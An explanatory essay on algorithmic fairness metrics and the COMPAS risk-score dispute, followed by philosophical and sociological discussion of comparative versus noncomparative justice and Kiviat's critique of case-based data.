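# Social-science critiques of comparative fairness metrics in algorithmic decision making

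## What do fairness metrics compare?

Algorithmic fairness research studies whether software treats people fairly when it makes decisions about them or helps someone else make them. Computer scientists, philosophers, lawyers and sociologists in the field disagree about what fairness is. Computer scientists mostly define it with fairness metrics, which are numbers or conditions computed from a system's decisions to see whether they are fair. Nearly all of these metrics compare how one person or group is treated with how another is. Critics object that this leaves out whether each person gets what he or she is owed, however others fare. Their objection rests on a philosophical distinction between comparative and non-comparative justice.

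A decision system is software that makes or informs a decision about who receives a benefit or a burden. Loans and bail are the usual examples, both used in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness*. A bank fits a statistical model to records of past borrowers, including who defaulted, uses it to score new applicants, and refuses those whose risk of default is above a cut-off. For bail, a model estimates how likely an arrested person is to commit another crime, and a judge looks at the estimate when setting bail. Some systems give only a yes or a no, while others give a probability. If a tool gives ten people a 70% risk of reoffending and seven of them reoffend, the tool did well, but nobody can tell from one person's outcome whether the 70% was correct.

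Here, the outcome is what the system is meant to predict, such as loan default or a new offence. A flag is a prediction that a person will have that outcome. A group's base rate, written p, is the share of its members who actually have the outcome.

### The metrics in words and formulas

Demographic parity, also known as statistical parity, is the simplest. It holds when the system flags the same share of each group:

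P(flag | group A) = P(flag | group B)

The vertical bar means "given", so the left side is the probability of a flag given that the person belongs to group A. Checking this condition requires no data on what people went on to do, and *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds* (2026) gives that as the reason many legal and professional frameworks have adopted it. It has two well-known weaknesses, which Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016) illustrate with loans in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*. First, a bank could choose borrowers carefully in one group and carelessly in the other, and still pass if the percentages matched. This can happen without malice when the bank has little data on the second group. Second, if the groups default at different rates, a bank that predicted every default perfectly would fail. The condition is even harder to justify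 for bail, and Chouldechova (2017) sets it aside for that reason in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, a statistical study of reoffending scores.

Predictive parity brings in the outcome. It holds when a flag is right equally often in each group:

P(outcome | flag, group A) = P(outcome | flag, group B)

Statisticians call the quantity on each side the positive predictive value, or PPV.

Calibration asks for something similar from the score itself, before anyone has chosen a cut-off. Among people with the same score s, the same share should have the outcome in each group, and this should hold for every s:

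P(outcome | score = s, group A) = P(outcome | score = s, group B)

A stricter version also requires the share to equal the score, so that in every group, 70% of the people who score 0.7 have the outcome.

A calibrated score can fail predictive parity. Suppose the cut-off is 0.5, everyone above it in group A scores 0.9, and everyone above it in group B scores 0.6. A given score corresponds to the same probability in both groups, yet a flag is right 90% of the time in A and 60% in B. *Fair Decisions from Calibrated Scores* (2026) reports a similar gap with real American credit scores. The most accurate rule built on calibrated scores was right about 91% of the white applicants it predicted would repay and 79% of the Black ones. An adjusted rule brought both figures to 91% and lowered overall accuracy only slightly, from 88.2% to 86.8%.

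Equalised odds, which Hardt, Price and Srebro proposed, starts from what people actually do and works back to how the system treated them. It holds when people with the same outcome have the same chance of a flag, whichever group they belong to:

P(flag | outcome, group A) = P(flag | outcome, group B)

P(flag | no outcome, group A) = P(flag | no outcome, group B)

The first line amounts to comparing false negative rates (FNR), the share of people with the outcome whom the system misses in each group. The second line compares false positive rates (FPR), the share of people without the outcome whom the system flags. A perfect predictor satisfies this condition, though it may not satisfy demographic parity. Hardt and colleagues also offer a weaker version called equal opportunity. For loans, it requires only that people who would repay have the same chance of getting a loan in each group.

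People are often confused about the denominator of the false positive rate, which is everyone without the outcome, whether or not the system flagged them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy instead divides by everyone the system flagged. This gives one minus the positive predictive value, so a comparison of false positive rates becomes a comparison of predictive values.

Individual fairness does without groups. Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011), in *Fairness Through Awareness*, start from the idea that people who are similar for the task at hand should get similar treatment. They assume a distance d(x, x′) that is small when two people x and x′ are alike in the ways that matter for the task; where such a distance would come from is a hard problem of its own. If f(x) is the chance that person x gets the loan, the condition for every pair of people is:

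|f(x) − f(x′)| ≤ L · d(x, x′)

The number L limits how differently the system may treat two people who differ by a given amount. With L = 1 and two applicants at distance 0.1, their chances of approval may differ by at most ten percentage points. An ordinary cut-off violates this condition because it always approves an applicant just above it and always rejects a nearly identical one just below. Dwork and colleagues therefore have the system assign each applicant a probability of approval and then decide by lottery. Ben-David, Gourdeau and colleagues point out in *What's Individual about Individual Fairness?* that if decisions cannot be random and applicants vary continuously, the only rules that satisfy the condition treat everybody identically.

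### One tool and two groups

A hypothetical tool predicts reoffending in two groups of 100 people each. In group A, 50 people would reoffend. The tool flags 50 people, 40 of them correctly. In group B, 20 people would reoffend. The tool flags 20 people, 16 of them correctly.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, would reoffend | 40 | 16 |
| Flagged, would not reoffend | 10 | 4 |
| Not flagged, would reoffend | 10 | 4 |
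| Not flagged, would not reoffend | 40 | 76 |
| Flags that are right (PPV) | 80% | 80% |
| Reoffenders missed (FNR) | 20% | 20% |
| Non-reoffenders flagged (FPR) | 10 of 50 = 20% | 4 of 80 = 5% |

The tool satisfies predictive parity because its flags are equally likely to be correct in both groups, so a judge has no reason to trust them less in one group than in the other. It also misses one reoffender in five in both groups. But it fails equalised odds because someone who would not reoffend is four times as likely to be flagged in group A as in group B. Demographic parity fails too, because the tool flags 50% of group A and 20% of group B.

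Nobody has rigged the tool. The pattern follows from an identity that Chouldechova uses to explain the COMPAS figures below, and which holds for any tool and any group:

FPR = [p / (1 − p)] × [(1 − PPV) / PPV] × (1 − FNR)

The false positive rate can be derived by counting. Out of N people, Np would reoffend, and the tool flags a share (1 − FNR) of them, giving Np(1 − FNR) correct flags. For each correct flag there are (1 − PPV)/PPV false ones, so a PPV of 80% means one false flag for every four correct ones. Multiplying this ratio by the number of correct flags gives the number of false flags. Dividing that by the N(1 − p) people who would not reoffend gives the false positive rate, and N cancels.

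For group A, the three factors are 1, 0.25 and 0.8, which gives a false positive rate of 0.20. For group B, they are 0.25, 0.25 and 0.8, which gives 0.05. Only the first factor, which depends on the base rate, differs. If two groups have the same PPV and FNR but different base rates, their false positive rates must differ. The one exception is a tool whose flags are never wrong, because the middle factor is then zero and so are both false positive rates.

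Every repair to the example makes another row of the table unequal. Suppose we lower group A's false positive rate to 5% and keep 80% of its flags correct. The identity then requires the tool to catch only 20% of group A's reoffenders, so it misses 40 of the 50. Or suppose we flag more people in group B until its false positive rate reaches 20%, and keep the share of missed reoffenders where it was. The tool then flags 16 people wrongly and 16 correctly, so only half of the flags in group B are right, compared with four out of five in group A.

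### The COMPAS dispute

The field took its present shape from a 2016 argument in which the two sides compared different metrics. COMPAS, a risk tool that Northpointe sold to American courts, rates defendants from 1 to 10 using criminal records and a long questionnaire that does not ask about race. In May 2016, ProPublica's investigative article *Machine Bias* accused COMPAS of bias against Black defendants.

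ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* matched defendants' COMPAS scores from Broward County, Florida, with their later records. Officials there used the scores mainly to decide whom to release before trial. The analysis counted a new arrest within two years as reoffending and any score above "low" as a flag. Among defendants who were not rearrested, COMPAS had flagged 44.9% of Black defendants and 23.5% of white defendants. Among those who were rearrested, it had failed to flag 28.0% of Black defendants and 47.7% of white defendants.

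Northpointe's *Response to ProPublica* rejected the conclusion of racial bias. The company based its case on predictive parity, which ProPublica's own tables roughly support: 63% of the flagged Black defendants were rearrested and 59% of the flagged white ones. In September Flores, Bechtel and Lowenkamp, who were outside the company, reached a similar view in *False Positives, False Negatives, and False Analyses*. They reanalysed the same data by risk band and found that rearrest rates for white and Black defendants were 29% and 35% in the low band, 53% and 56% in the medium band, and 73% and 75% in the high band. They also objected that the reporters had grouped medium scores with high ones. But even when ProPublica counted only high scores as flags, Black defendants were three times as likely as white ones to be falsely flagged.

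In its reply to Northpointe, ProPublica granted that one would expect more flags in a group with more rearrests, but said this explanation was incomplete. It quoted the statistician Andrew Gelman, who thought such a system might be unbiased from the sentencer's point of view but biased from the defendant's. A judge wants to know how often flagged defendants reoffend, while a defendant who does not intend to reoffend wants to know how likely such people are to be flagged.

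Both sides' calculations were broadly correct. In the data that Chouldechova used, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended, so equal predictive values guaranteed unequal error rates of some kind. With ProPublica's counts, the Black false positive rate is 1.9 times the white one. The identity implies that the difference in base rates alone would make it 1.6 times as high. COMPAS also caught a larger share of Black reoffenders (72% against 52%), which raises the ratio, and its flags were slightly more often right for Black defendants, which lowers it. The base rates therefore made some imbalance unavoidable but did not fix its size, since a different cut-off or score would have divided the errors differently.

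### How general the conflict is

*Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016) proves a version of the same conflict for scores, with no cut-off involved. It considers three conditions: the score is calibrated in the strict sense within each group, people who reoffend have the same average score in both groups, and so do people who do not reoffend. A score can meet all three only if the groups have equal base rates or the data allow perfect prediction. It can come close to meeting all three only if one of those cases nearly holds. The theorem does not depend on how the scores are produced, so it applies to a panel of human judges as well as to software.

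The reason is short enough to give here, along the lines of the proof in Matsui Smola and Smola (2026), in *The Pokémon Theorem*. Call the average score of reoffenders y and that of non-reoffenders x, the same in both groups. Calibration makes a group's average score equal to its base rate, so for each group p = p·y + (1 − p)·x. Subtracting one group's equation from the other's leaves

p_A − p_B = (p_A − p_B)(y − x)

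If the base rates differ between groups, the average score of reoffenders must be 1 higher than the average score of everyone else. Scores run from 0 to 1, so every reoffender scores 1 and everyone else 0, which is perfect prediction.

Demographic parity also conflicts with equal error rates when groups reoffend at different rates. A tool with the same error rates in both groups will flag a larger share of the group with the higher reoffending rate, unless its flags carry no information. Matsui Smola and Smola show that when base rates differ, no useful, imperfect score can satisfy any two of three conditions: the same distribution of scores in each group, the same distribution among people with the same outcome, and the same meaning for each score. They trace the dispute to well before COMPAS, to the 1960s and 1970s, when researchers on educational and employment tests proposed rival definitions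 of a fair test and found that they could not all be satisfied at once.

Their own theorem goes further and covers any finite list of criteria. Each criterion requires some quantity to have the same average in both groups. A finite list covers only finitely many quantities, so if the groups' data differ at all, the average of some other quantity will differ, even when base rates are equal. The theorem is correct, but it counts every statistical difference between groups as a violated criterion, including differences nobody would consider unjust. In practice, it shows only that passing a list of comparisons does not guarantee that a system is fair.

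*Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior* (2026) avoids the impossibility result by treating base rates as changeable. In its model, people decide whether to comply with a rule partly based on the consequences of being classified one way or another. A designer can therefore equalise both error rates and base rates across groups, which makes the predictive values equal too. This is consistent with the impossibility theorem, which makes an exception for equal base rates. But when compliance is systematically more burdensome for one group, the base rates become equal only if classification has greater consequences for that group, so the groups face unequal stakes instead of unequal error rates.

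### Why one person is not enough

If we remove group B from the worked example, the tool still flags 50 people in group A, ten of whom would not have reoffended, and its false positive rate is still 20%. But we can no longer say whether the tool satisfies equalised odds, because that metric compares error rates between groups. Demographic parity, predictive parity and calibration as defined above also require a second group. Individual fairness requires only a second person whose similarity to the first can be measured.

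The strict version of calibration is a partial exception because it can be checked within a single group. If a tool assigns a 30% risk to people of whom 60% reoffend, it is miscalibrated. This still requires data on many people, since nobody can check a probability against one person, and it reveals only inaccuracy. It becomes a test of fairness between groups when Kleinberg and colleagues require the same accuracy in every group, so that a judge has no reason to interpret the same score differently for different groups.

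Ben-David and colleagues make comparison between people a requirement of fairness. Under their definition, every decision rule is fair if the data contain only one kind of person, and for an individual notion of fairness, evidence of unfairness must involve at least two people. They give the example of a university applicant who is rejected, studies elsewhere and graduates with distinction. This shows that the university made a mistake, but the charge of unfairness is stronger if the applicant can point to a friend from the same school who got in with lower grades. They acknowledge that this is a choice about how to use the word "fair". They treat whether a decision about one individual is correct as a matter of noncomparative justice, where what a person is due does not depend on how anyone else fares.

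ProPublica's article also made its case by comparing two people. An 18-year-old Black woman who had picked up a child's bicycle and scooter from the street got a score of 8, and two years later she had no new charges. A 41-year-old white man with convictions for armed robbery got a 3 and was later imprisoned for breaking into a warehouse. The contrast makes readers call her score unfair, but she would have had the same score if he had never come through the jail.

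## What is the difference between comparative and noncomparative justice?

Someone who complains of unjust treatment may mean "I got less than she did" or "I got less than I should have". The young woman in ProPublica's article could complain that the older man got a lower score, or that a high score was wrong for her whatever anyone else got.

The American philosopher Joel Feinberg gave these complaints separate names. In *Social Philosophy* (1973) and the paper *Noncomparative Justice* (1974), he started from the traditional idea that justice means giving people their due. He called justice comparative when working out someone's due requires knowing how other people fare or what they can claim, and noncomparative when facts about that person are enough. Wang and Liu (2019), in *比较性还是内在性* ("Comparative or Intrinsic"), point out that the book deals mainly with the comparative kind and the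 paper with the noncomparative kind. They add that later writers have mostly treated the distinction as a contest between equality and desert (what a person merits because of what he or she has done or is).

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Justice* explains the distinction with a pie. Justice is comparative when, to know how large a slice John should get, we have to know how many other people have a claim to the pie and what rule governs the sharing. It is noncomparative if someone has already promised John the whole pie, because he can then claim all of it however many other people there are.

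Feinberg's comparative cases include sharing out goods, awarding prizes and applying a general rule to the people it covers. His noncomparative cases include punishment, grading on merit and judgments of character. If a court jails an innocent woman, we don't have to compare her sentence with anyone else's to know that it has wronged her. A man who wrongly takes his neighbour for a thief treats that neighbour unjustly, even if he thinks the same of everyone else on the street. Feinberg thought that in such cases we measure each person against an objective standard and not against other people.

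Some activities can be either comparative or noncomparative. The legal philosopher Deborah Hellman gives the example of grading, as Aziz Huq recounts in a 2017 review for Jotwell, an online journal about legal scholarship. A professor who grades on a curve has to rank the students against each other, while one who grades to a fixed standard can mark one essay without reading the others.

A claim about desert can also be comparative in one part and not in another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy separates what a person deserves from the basis for deserving it. Being the best student in a class is a comparative basis, but the reward might be a fixed prize. A worker might deserve an absolute amount, such as a living wage, or a comparative one, such as twice what a colleague earns.

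### Does giving everyone their due make treatment equal?

The legal scholars Raleigh Hannah Levine and Russell Pannier reduced the distinction to three rules in *Comparative and Noncomparative Justice* (2005), which they wrote as guidance for constitutional courts. The two rules of comparative justice are to treat people alike if they are alike in the relevant respects, and differently if they differ in those respects. The one rule of noncomparative justice is to treat each person as he or she deserves. Levine and Pannier claim that noncomparative justice entails comparative justice, but not the reverse.

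Their claim is easier to follow with some notation. Let F be all the features of a person that bear on what he or she deserves, and d(F) the treatment that someone with those features deserves. Noncomparative justice requires that everyone receive d(F). If everyone does, two people with the same F receive the same treatment. Two people who differ in a relevant respect receive different treatments, if a "relevant" difference is one that changes what a person deserves. Giving each person d(F) therefore satisfies both comparative precepts without comparing anyone.

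A court can treat like cases alike without giving anyone what they deserve, for example by sentencing every car thief to death. Honoré made a related point in *Social Justice* before Feinberg wrote. If people had a claim only to equal shares, a government could satisfy it by distributing misery equally.

In at least two kinds of case, a society can give everyone their due without achieving comparative justice, so comparative justice needs separate attention.

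Comparative and noncomparative justice can differ over benefits that nobody has a right to. Suppose a grandmother, who owes her grandchildren no presents, gives one of them a bicycle and the other nothing. Neither child has been denied anything they had a right to, so noncomparative justice is satisfied. Yet most people would say she has treated the second child unfairly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy likewise says that someone giving gifts to children or friends ought to treat the recipients fairly, though no one may force the giver to do so.

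A defender of the entailment might answer that the second child has a conditional right. Simons (2016), in *Discrimination is a Comparative Injustice*, shows that some conditional rights are noncomparative. A state might have no duty to allow appeals against criminal convictions, but once it allows them, it could wrong a defendant by charging a fee he can't pay, regardless of how it treats everyone else. But the second child's conditional right would have to be a right to a present if the first child gets one, and that is a comparative right.

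In the other kind of case, desert fixes a range of treatments rather than a single one. Hurka, in *Desert*, doubts that any crime has a punishment that is right to the day. At best there is a vague range, perhaps from one to two years in prison, within which no sentence is better deserved than another. One judge may then give a burglar one year while another gives an equally guilty burglar two. Both burglars get what they deserve, but their unequal sentences violate the first comparative precept.

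The second precept can fail as well. Suppose a somewhat worse crime deserves between eighteen months and three years. A judge could give the worse offender eighteen months and the lesser offender two years, and each sentence would still fall within its band. So the entailment needs an extra premise, that each person deserves exactly one treatment. If Hurka is right, that premise is false for criminal sentences in general. He concludes that justice gives a reason for uniform sentencing rules even if every judge is faultless. But the band also limits how much inequality can arise this way. If two equally guilty people each deserve between one and two years, vagueness can't explain a ten-year sentence for one of them.

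Levine and Pannier think noncomparative justice is more basic, but they still want decision-makers to compare cases as a check on misjudgement and bad faith. If giving people their due produces equal treatment of equals, then unequal treatment of equals is a sign that someone did not get their due.

Avraham and Statman (2013), in *More on the Comparative Nature of Desert*, consider a judge who gives Adam ten years and Eve five for the same crime. Either Adam's sentence is too harsh, or Eve's is too light, or both are wrong. We can't tell which from the comparison, but it gives us a reason to investigate, and we may find an honest error or a prejudice against Adam's group. Comparing sentences reveals errors only if they are uneven, so it would not expose a judge who doubled everyone's deserved sentence.

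### When one of two guilty people escapes

The two kinds of justice seem to conflict when two people are equally guilty and only one gets the punishment they both deserve. In Avraham and Statman's example, Adam and Eve arrive at the gates of heaven with equally terrible records. God sends Adam to hell forever and Eve for one year. When Adam protests, God replies that Adam got what he deserves and has no reason to complain.

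On a purely noncomparative view, God is right. Only Eve's sentence is wrong, and Adam has no more standing to complain about it than anyone else. Ernest van den Haag, a defender of the death penalty, argued this way about American executions. He thought that if death is the just punishment for a murder, it is just for each murderer who receives it, even if the authorities discriminate in choosing which of the guilty to execute.

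Many arguments for penal reform rest on how unequally punishment falls on poor people and people of colour. Yost (2015) describes a "noncomparativist challenge" to such arguments: if the justice of a punishment does not depend on who else gets punished, the unequal distribution is not itself unjust.

On the comparative view, Adam should get no more than Eve got. Followed strictly, and leaving aside deterrence and public safety, this view would require prisons to release everyone who had served as long as the most leniently treated person with a similar record. Hurka and the philosopher Shelly Kagan avoid this result by weighing comparative desert against noncomparative desert.

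Avraham and Statman defend a position between the two. They think inequality in punishment has no moral importance in itself, but matters because it casts doubt on whether Adam deserved his sentence and often expresses disrespect for him. Suppose we are sure that he deserved ten years, but the judge would have given him five if he had belonged to another race. Adam then has a real grievance. If instead the prison has only one free place and Adam loses the judge's coin toss for it, Avraham and Statman are much less troubled. They see nothing to worry about where there is neither doubt nor disrespect.

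For their argument to work, Avraham and Statman have to explain how a bad motive can make it wrong to give Adam a punishment he deserves. Philosophers such as Mill and Ross held that an act can be right whatever its motive. Avraham and Statman side with Steven Sverdlik, who thinks that motives sometimes affect whether an act is right. One of his examples is a homeowner who refuses to sell to someone out of racism. Avraham and Statman argue that making a person suffer is normally wrong, that a legitimate system of punishment removes the wrong, and that a disrespectful motive brings it back.

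This accounts well for the racist judge, but the coin toss is harder for them to explain. They compare it to random police patrols, where nobody can complain of being caught because everyone had the same chance beforehand. But having the same chance as others is itself a form of equality, and their argument seems to depend largely on it. If the judge, out of carelessness and not contempt, chose a weighted coin that gave Adam a 90% chance of prison, Adam would still seem to have a complaint. Hurka accepts that equal prospects matter, and offers this as one reason why unsolved murders, which leave some murderers unpunished, seem less unjust than racial discrimination in executions. If policing is equally limited everywhere, all murderers run the same risk of being punished.

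A similar conflict can arise over benefits. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of several scholars who are about equally deserving of an academic honour, when there aren't enough honours for all of them. Honouring some of them does the others a comparative injustice. Honouring none avoids that, but then they all get less than they deserve. Feinberg thought such conflicts were real. The philosopher Phillip Montague published a critical response in 1980.

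### Desert in punishment and in pay

Hurka calls noncomparative desert "individualistic", meaning that the value of a person's punishment depends on how close it comes to what that person deserves. He calls comparative desert "holistic", meaning that the value depends on the pattern of punishments across people. The best pattern is proportional. For example, if A's crime is twice as serious as B's, A's punishment should be twice as severe.

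| A's sentence | B's sentence | Does each get what he deserves? | Are the sentences in proportion? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 years | 2 years | Yes | Yes |
| 8 years | 4 years | No, both are too harsh | Yes |
| 2 years | 1 year | No, both are too light | Yes |
| 4 years | 1 year | A does, B does not | No |

Hurka thinks that a theory of punishment needs both principles because each has gaps. The holistic principle cannot be applied to a lone offender, and it ranks the first three rows equally. Under the individualistic principle, the only thing wrong with the last row is that B's sentence is too short. Moving from the last row to the third would only make matters worse by that principle, since A would then get too little as well. Hurka believes the change would be an improvement in one respect, though many philosophers reject this kind of levelling down, which makes treatment equal by bringing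 some people down to others' level.

Hurka gives some departures from desert more weight than others. He holds that a sentence one year too long is worse than one a year too short, and that punishing an innocent person is worse than letting an equally serious offender go free. He gets these results from curves that relate the severity of a punishment to its value. Each curve peaks at the deserved sentence and falls more steeply on the harsh side.

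Hurka thinks pay is different. He holds that people deserve income for what their work contributes to others and for the effort it takes, and that the two should be multiplied. Someone who works hard at counting blades of grass deserves no income for it, because the work contributes nothing. If a worker's contribution doubles and her effort stays the same, she deserves twice as much income. But Hurka argues that there is no specific amount she deserves independent of what other people earn.

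His main argument compares two economies, one poor and one rich, in which people do similar work with similar effort. Each pays its workers in exact proportion to contribution and effort, but incomes are much higher in the rich one. To keep other values out of the comparison, he stipulates that people in both are equally happy. He sees no way in which either economy gives people more of what they deserve. Hurka reports that Feinberg reached the same conclusion and contrasted pay with punishment. Two penal codes can both be perfectly proportional while one is unjust because it executes car thieves.

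Hurka also draws on how people argue about pay. When one sports star gets a large raise, others of similar ability ask for the same, although they had not complained about their old salaries. In the late 1970s, British trade unionists objected to wage restraint because it was narrowing the pay gaps between grades of worker.

These examples show that people care about relative pay, but not that it is all they care about. A worker on starvation wages might say that her pay is unjust even if everyone in the country is paid on the same scale. Hurka can accept this as a complaint about need, since he allows that a full theory of distributive justice may include principles of need alongside desert. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy classes such "sufficiency" principles, on which everyone should have enough, as plainly noncomparative. It adds that they leave questions open when there isn't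 enough for everyone, such as whether to ensure that as many people as possible have enough or to keep the total shortfall small.

A noncomparative complaint is easier to make about punishment than about pay. We can say that five years is too long for shoplifting without knowing anything about other sentences. To make the same kind of complaint about a wage or any other benefit, we have to say what determines the right amount, whether that is need, a promise or a legal right.

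### Is "treat likes alike" an empty rule?

The legal scholar Peter Westen argued in *The Empty Idea of Equality* (1982) that the principle of treating likes alike has no content of its own. Any two people are alike in some ways and different in others, so the principle can only mean that we should treat people alike if they are alike by some standard. But a standard that picks out the relevant people also determines how to treat them. If the law gives every adult the vote and an official turns away an adult woman, he has wronged her because she is an adult, whether or not he let her brother vote. Westen concluded that we should give up talk of equality because it is superfluous and tends to confuse people.

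His argument resembles Levine and Pannier's entailment but has a more drastic conclusion, and the same kind of case counts against it. Simons describes a judge who sentences a defendant to three years, then realises that the right sentence was five but cannot legally increase it. An equally guilty accomplice has yet to be sentenced. Simons thinks the judge may legitimately give him three years too. Since the standard for the crime requires five, the only reason to give him three is that the first defendant got three.

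Westen could reply, correctly, that the judge is following another standard, namely that accomplices with equal guilt should serve equal time. But that standard concerns how one person's treatment relates to another's. It has plenty of content, and it would be just as comparative without the word "equality." In *Is Equality a Totally Empty Idea?*, the legal scholar Anthony D'Amato observed that Westen's thesis is so absolute that a single counterexample would defeat it, and offered a hypothetical from his constitutional law classes.

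Part of Westen's argument survives and is still useful. The bare formula "treat likes alike" can't settle a dispute until someone specifies the respects in which people must be alike. But the formula isn't useless, because it implies that a difference in treatment calls for a reason. Some principles of equality also specify whom to compare, such as "Parents should treat their children equally."

### Fairness as claims met in proportion

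The philosopher John Broome, in his paper *Fairness* (1990), combines the two kinds of justice in a single account. He defines a claim as a reason why a particular person should have something, where the reason is a duty owed to that person. If curing one of two patients with a drug would benefit many other people, that is a reason to give her the drug, but it isn't a claim of hers. According to Broome, fairness requires that claims be satisfied in proportion to their strength.

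A bankrupt man owes Ann $60,000 and Ben $30,000 but has only $45,000 left. To treat them fairly, he should pay Ann $30,000 and Ben $15,000, half of what he owes each. The debts are noncomparative, since what he owes Ann does not depend on what he owes Ben. The comparison is between how fully he repays each debt.

On this account, paying both debts in full is fair, and so is paying neither. If the man pays neither, Ann and Ben can both complain that they did not get their money, but not that he treated them unfairly relative to each other. Broome accepts such results because he regards fairness as only one of the things that matter. Other considerations can outweigh it, and it would usually be foolish to waste a good to be fair.

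Some goods can't be divided, such as a kidney to which two patients have equal claims. Broome recommends a lottery in such cases, because an equal chance gives each patient a partial substitute for the kidney. A lottery could also be used to allocate the academic honours, though the scholars who lost would still have less than they deserved.

Broome's account fits best where it is clear what claims people have. It fits the case of the grandmother's bicycle less well, because neither grandchild started with a claim to a present. Either the grandmother did nothing unfair, which is hard to believe, or giving a present to one grandchild creates a claim for the other.

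### Two concepts of discrimination

Hellman argues in *Two Concepts of Discrimination* (2016) that American lawyers and judges use two different ideas of discrimination. A law discriminates in the comparative sense when it fails to treat people as equals, and in the noncomparative sense, which she also calls "independent", when it fails to treat someone as that person is entitled to be treated.

Giving people the same treatment is not the same as treating them as equals. Huq notes that a state that jails a guilty man and an innocent one for the same crime treats them identically but not as equals. The comparative idea therefore needs a further account of what treating people as equals requires, as Westen would expect. Hellman's candidates include not acting out of hostility to a group and not denigrating its members.

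Her main example of the independent idea is the view that the state should never take a person's race into account. If people have a right to be treated this way, a court can find a violation by examining how officials handled one application. Another example is a right to define one's own gender identity, which she thinks underlies court decisions against laws based on sexual stereotypes.

Simons disagrees and thinks that all wrongful discrimination is comparative, since "discrimination" refers to unjustified distinctions between people. A white applicant who objects to affirmative action is complaining that a university rejected her and admitted a minority applicant with the same qualifications. He argues that she would have no complaint without that disadvantage. He considers stereotypes comparative too, because nobody can describe a fixed gender role without contrasting what society expects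 of men with what it expects of women.

Simons also tries to construct a case in which officials use race but nobody is worse off. The tax authority makes Black taxpayers file on 1 April and white taxpayers on 15 April, then swaps the dates every year. He admits that this policy is troubling and that a noncomparative right might explain why. But he thinks the better explanation is the history of racial inequality in the United States, which makes it wrong to use racial categories just for convenience.

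Hellman's reply, *Defending Two Concepts of Discrimination* (2016), separates three things people may mean when they call a claim comparative: the way the person words the complaint, the value that ultimately underlies the right, such as equality or freedom, and what she calls the claim's normative grounding, which is what we have to look at to decide whether the treatment was wrong. Only the grounding matters for her distinction. She agrees that people nearly always word complaints of discrimination as comparisons, because they notice how officials treated them when they see someone else do better, but this does not show that the comparison makes the treatment wrong.

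She illustrates the difference between grounding and ultimate value with a mandatory five-year sentence. A legislature might adopt it for the sake of equality, to reduce racial disparities in sentencing. But once the rule exists, we can tell whether an offender got the correct sentence without looking at anyone else's.

This answers Simons's explanation of the tax example, which concerns why racial categories are objectionable, not how we would identify a violation. It also weakens his point about gender roles. We may need to mention both sexes to describe a stereotype, but a law that confined men and women equally to their traditional roles would still wrong a woman who wanted to leave hers. The affirmative action example is less clear. If the applicant would drop her objection once the disadvantage disappeared, Simons has described her complaint correctly, whatever theory her lawyer adopts.

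The two kinds of wrong also have different remedies. Simons and Hellman agree that an authority can cure a purely comparative wrong by raising one person's treatment, lowering the other's or doing some of each, whereas curing a noncomparative wrong requires giving victims what they are entitled to. Simons adds that the contrast isn't perfectly sharp. A noncomparative entitlement may specify only a range, such as a sentence between three and five years, and some anti-discrimination statutes forbid employers to equalise pay by cutting anyone's wages.

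### Which of these is "fairness"?

Some of the disagreement is about words. Broome uses "fairness" only for how well people's claims are met relative to one another, and Ben-David and colleagues also reserve the word for comparisons. Feinberg used it more broadly and was willing to call an undeserved punishment unfair without any comparison, as are most people outside philosophy. An innocent man who goes to prison will say it isn't fair without thinking about other prisoners.

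Simons and Hellman have the same argument about the word "discrimination". Simons defines it as making unjustified distinctions, and Hellman objects that he is trying to win the dispute by definition. A definition can settle what we call a complaint, but not whether the complaint is justified. In Ben-David and colleagues' example, the university was unfair in the narrow sense to the applicant it rejected only if it treated someone comparable better, but it was unfair to him in the broad sense either way. People who use "fair" in different senses can still agree about everything the university did and what it should do now.

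Using "fair" narrowly, to mean only comparative justice, separates the question of whether people are treated alike from whether each gets what he deserves. But listeners may take the word in the broad sense and assume that both questions have been answered. A court that gives every defendant twice the sentence he deserves is fair in the narrow sense, but a defendant told only that the court is fair will probably not expect such a sentence.

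## Why do sociologists say that fairness research sees only comparisons?

A court that gave every defendant twice the sentence he deserved would pass a test of equal treatment. Sociologists have tried to explain why researchers who care about justice mostly use tests of this kind. The main statement of their critique is sociologist Barbara Kiviat's *The Moral Affordances of Construing People as Cases*, published in *Sociological Theory* in September 2023. She puts much of the blame on the data. Algorithms need standardized information about people, and she argues that this standard form draws attention to how people compare and away from what each is owed.

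Fazelpour and Lipton noticed the gap before Kiviat did. In *Algorithmic Fairness from a Non-ideal Perspective* (2020), they applied Feinberg's distinction to the field and found that virtually all of its ideals of fairness were comparative. They give the example of a judge who denies everyone parole regardless of the facts. Each prisoner can complain about how the judge should have treated him, but comparing him with the other prisoners won't reveal the wrong. Fazelpour and Lipton attribute the gap to researchers' habit of imagining a perfectly fair world, describing it as one with parity between groups, and measuring how far the real world is from it. Kiviat's explanation starts earlier, with the records that researchers have to work with.

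### From records to judgements

Her argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Algorithms need data that describe people as cases.
2. A case leaves out a person's intentions, the circumstances and the order of events.
3. Comparative and noncomparative justice require different information.
4. So data in the form of cases make comparative questions easy and noncomparative ones hard.

A case is a person recorded as a set of standard attributes, like a row in a spreadsheet. *Fairness Definitions Explained* (Verma and Rubin, 2018) describes a case it calls Alice, from the German Credit Dataset, a set of 1,000 loan applicants that fairness researchers often use. Alice wants to borrow 1,567 marks for a year to buy a television. She is 22 and married, owns a car and a house, has one dependant, has been in her skilled job for four years, and has kept up with her payments so far. The other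 999 applicants are recorded under the same headings, so a statistical model can find which attributes went with bad credit in the past and apply the pattern to Alice.

The first premise is true of scoring models like this one and less true of language models, which can process an applicant's letter as she wrote it. But anyone checking whether a language model treats men and women equally still has to put its decisions in a table with a column for sex.

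Kiviat contrasts cases with narratives, which describe a person through events, circumstances and intentions over time. Suppose two borrowers' records each show three late payments. One borrower was in hospital and paid everything back as soon as she got out. The other spent the money on a holiday and paid only when the lender threatened to sue. Most of us would judge them differently because of why they missed the payments and what they did next. The lender could add a column for hospital stays, but someone has to choose the columns in advance, and the fact that matters most about one borrower may not apply to anybody else.

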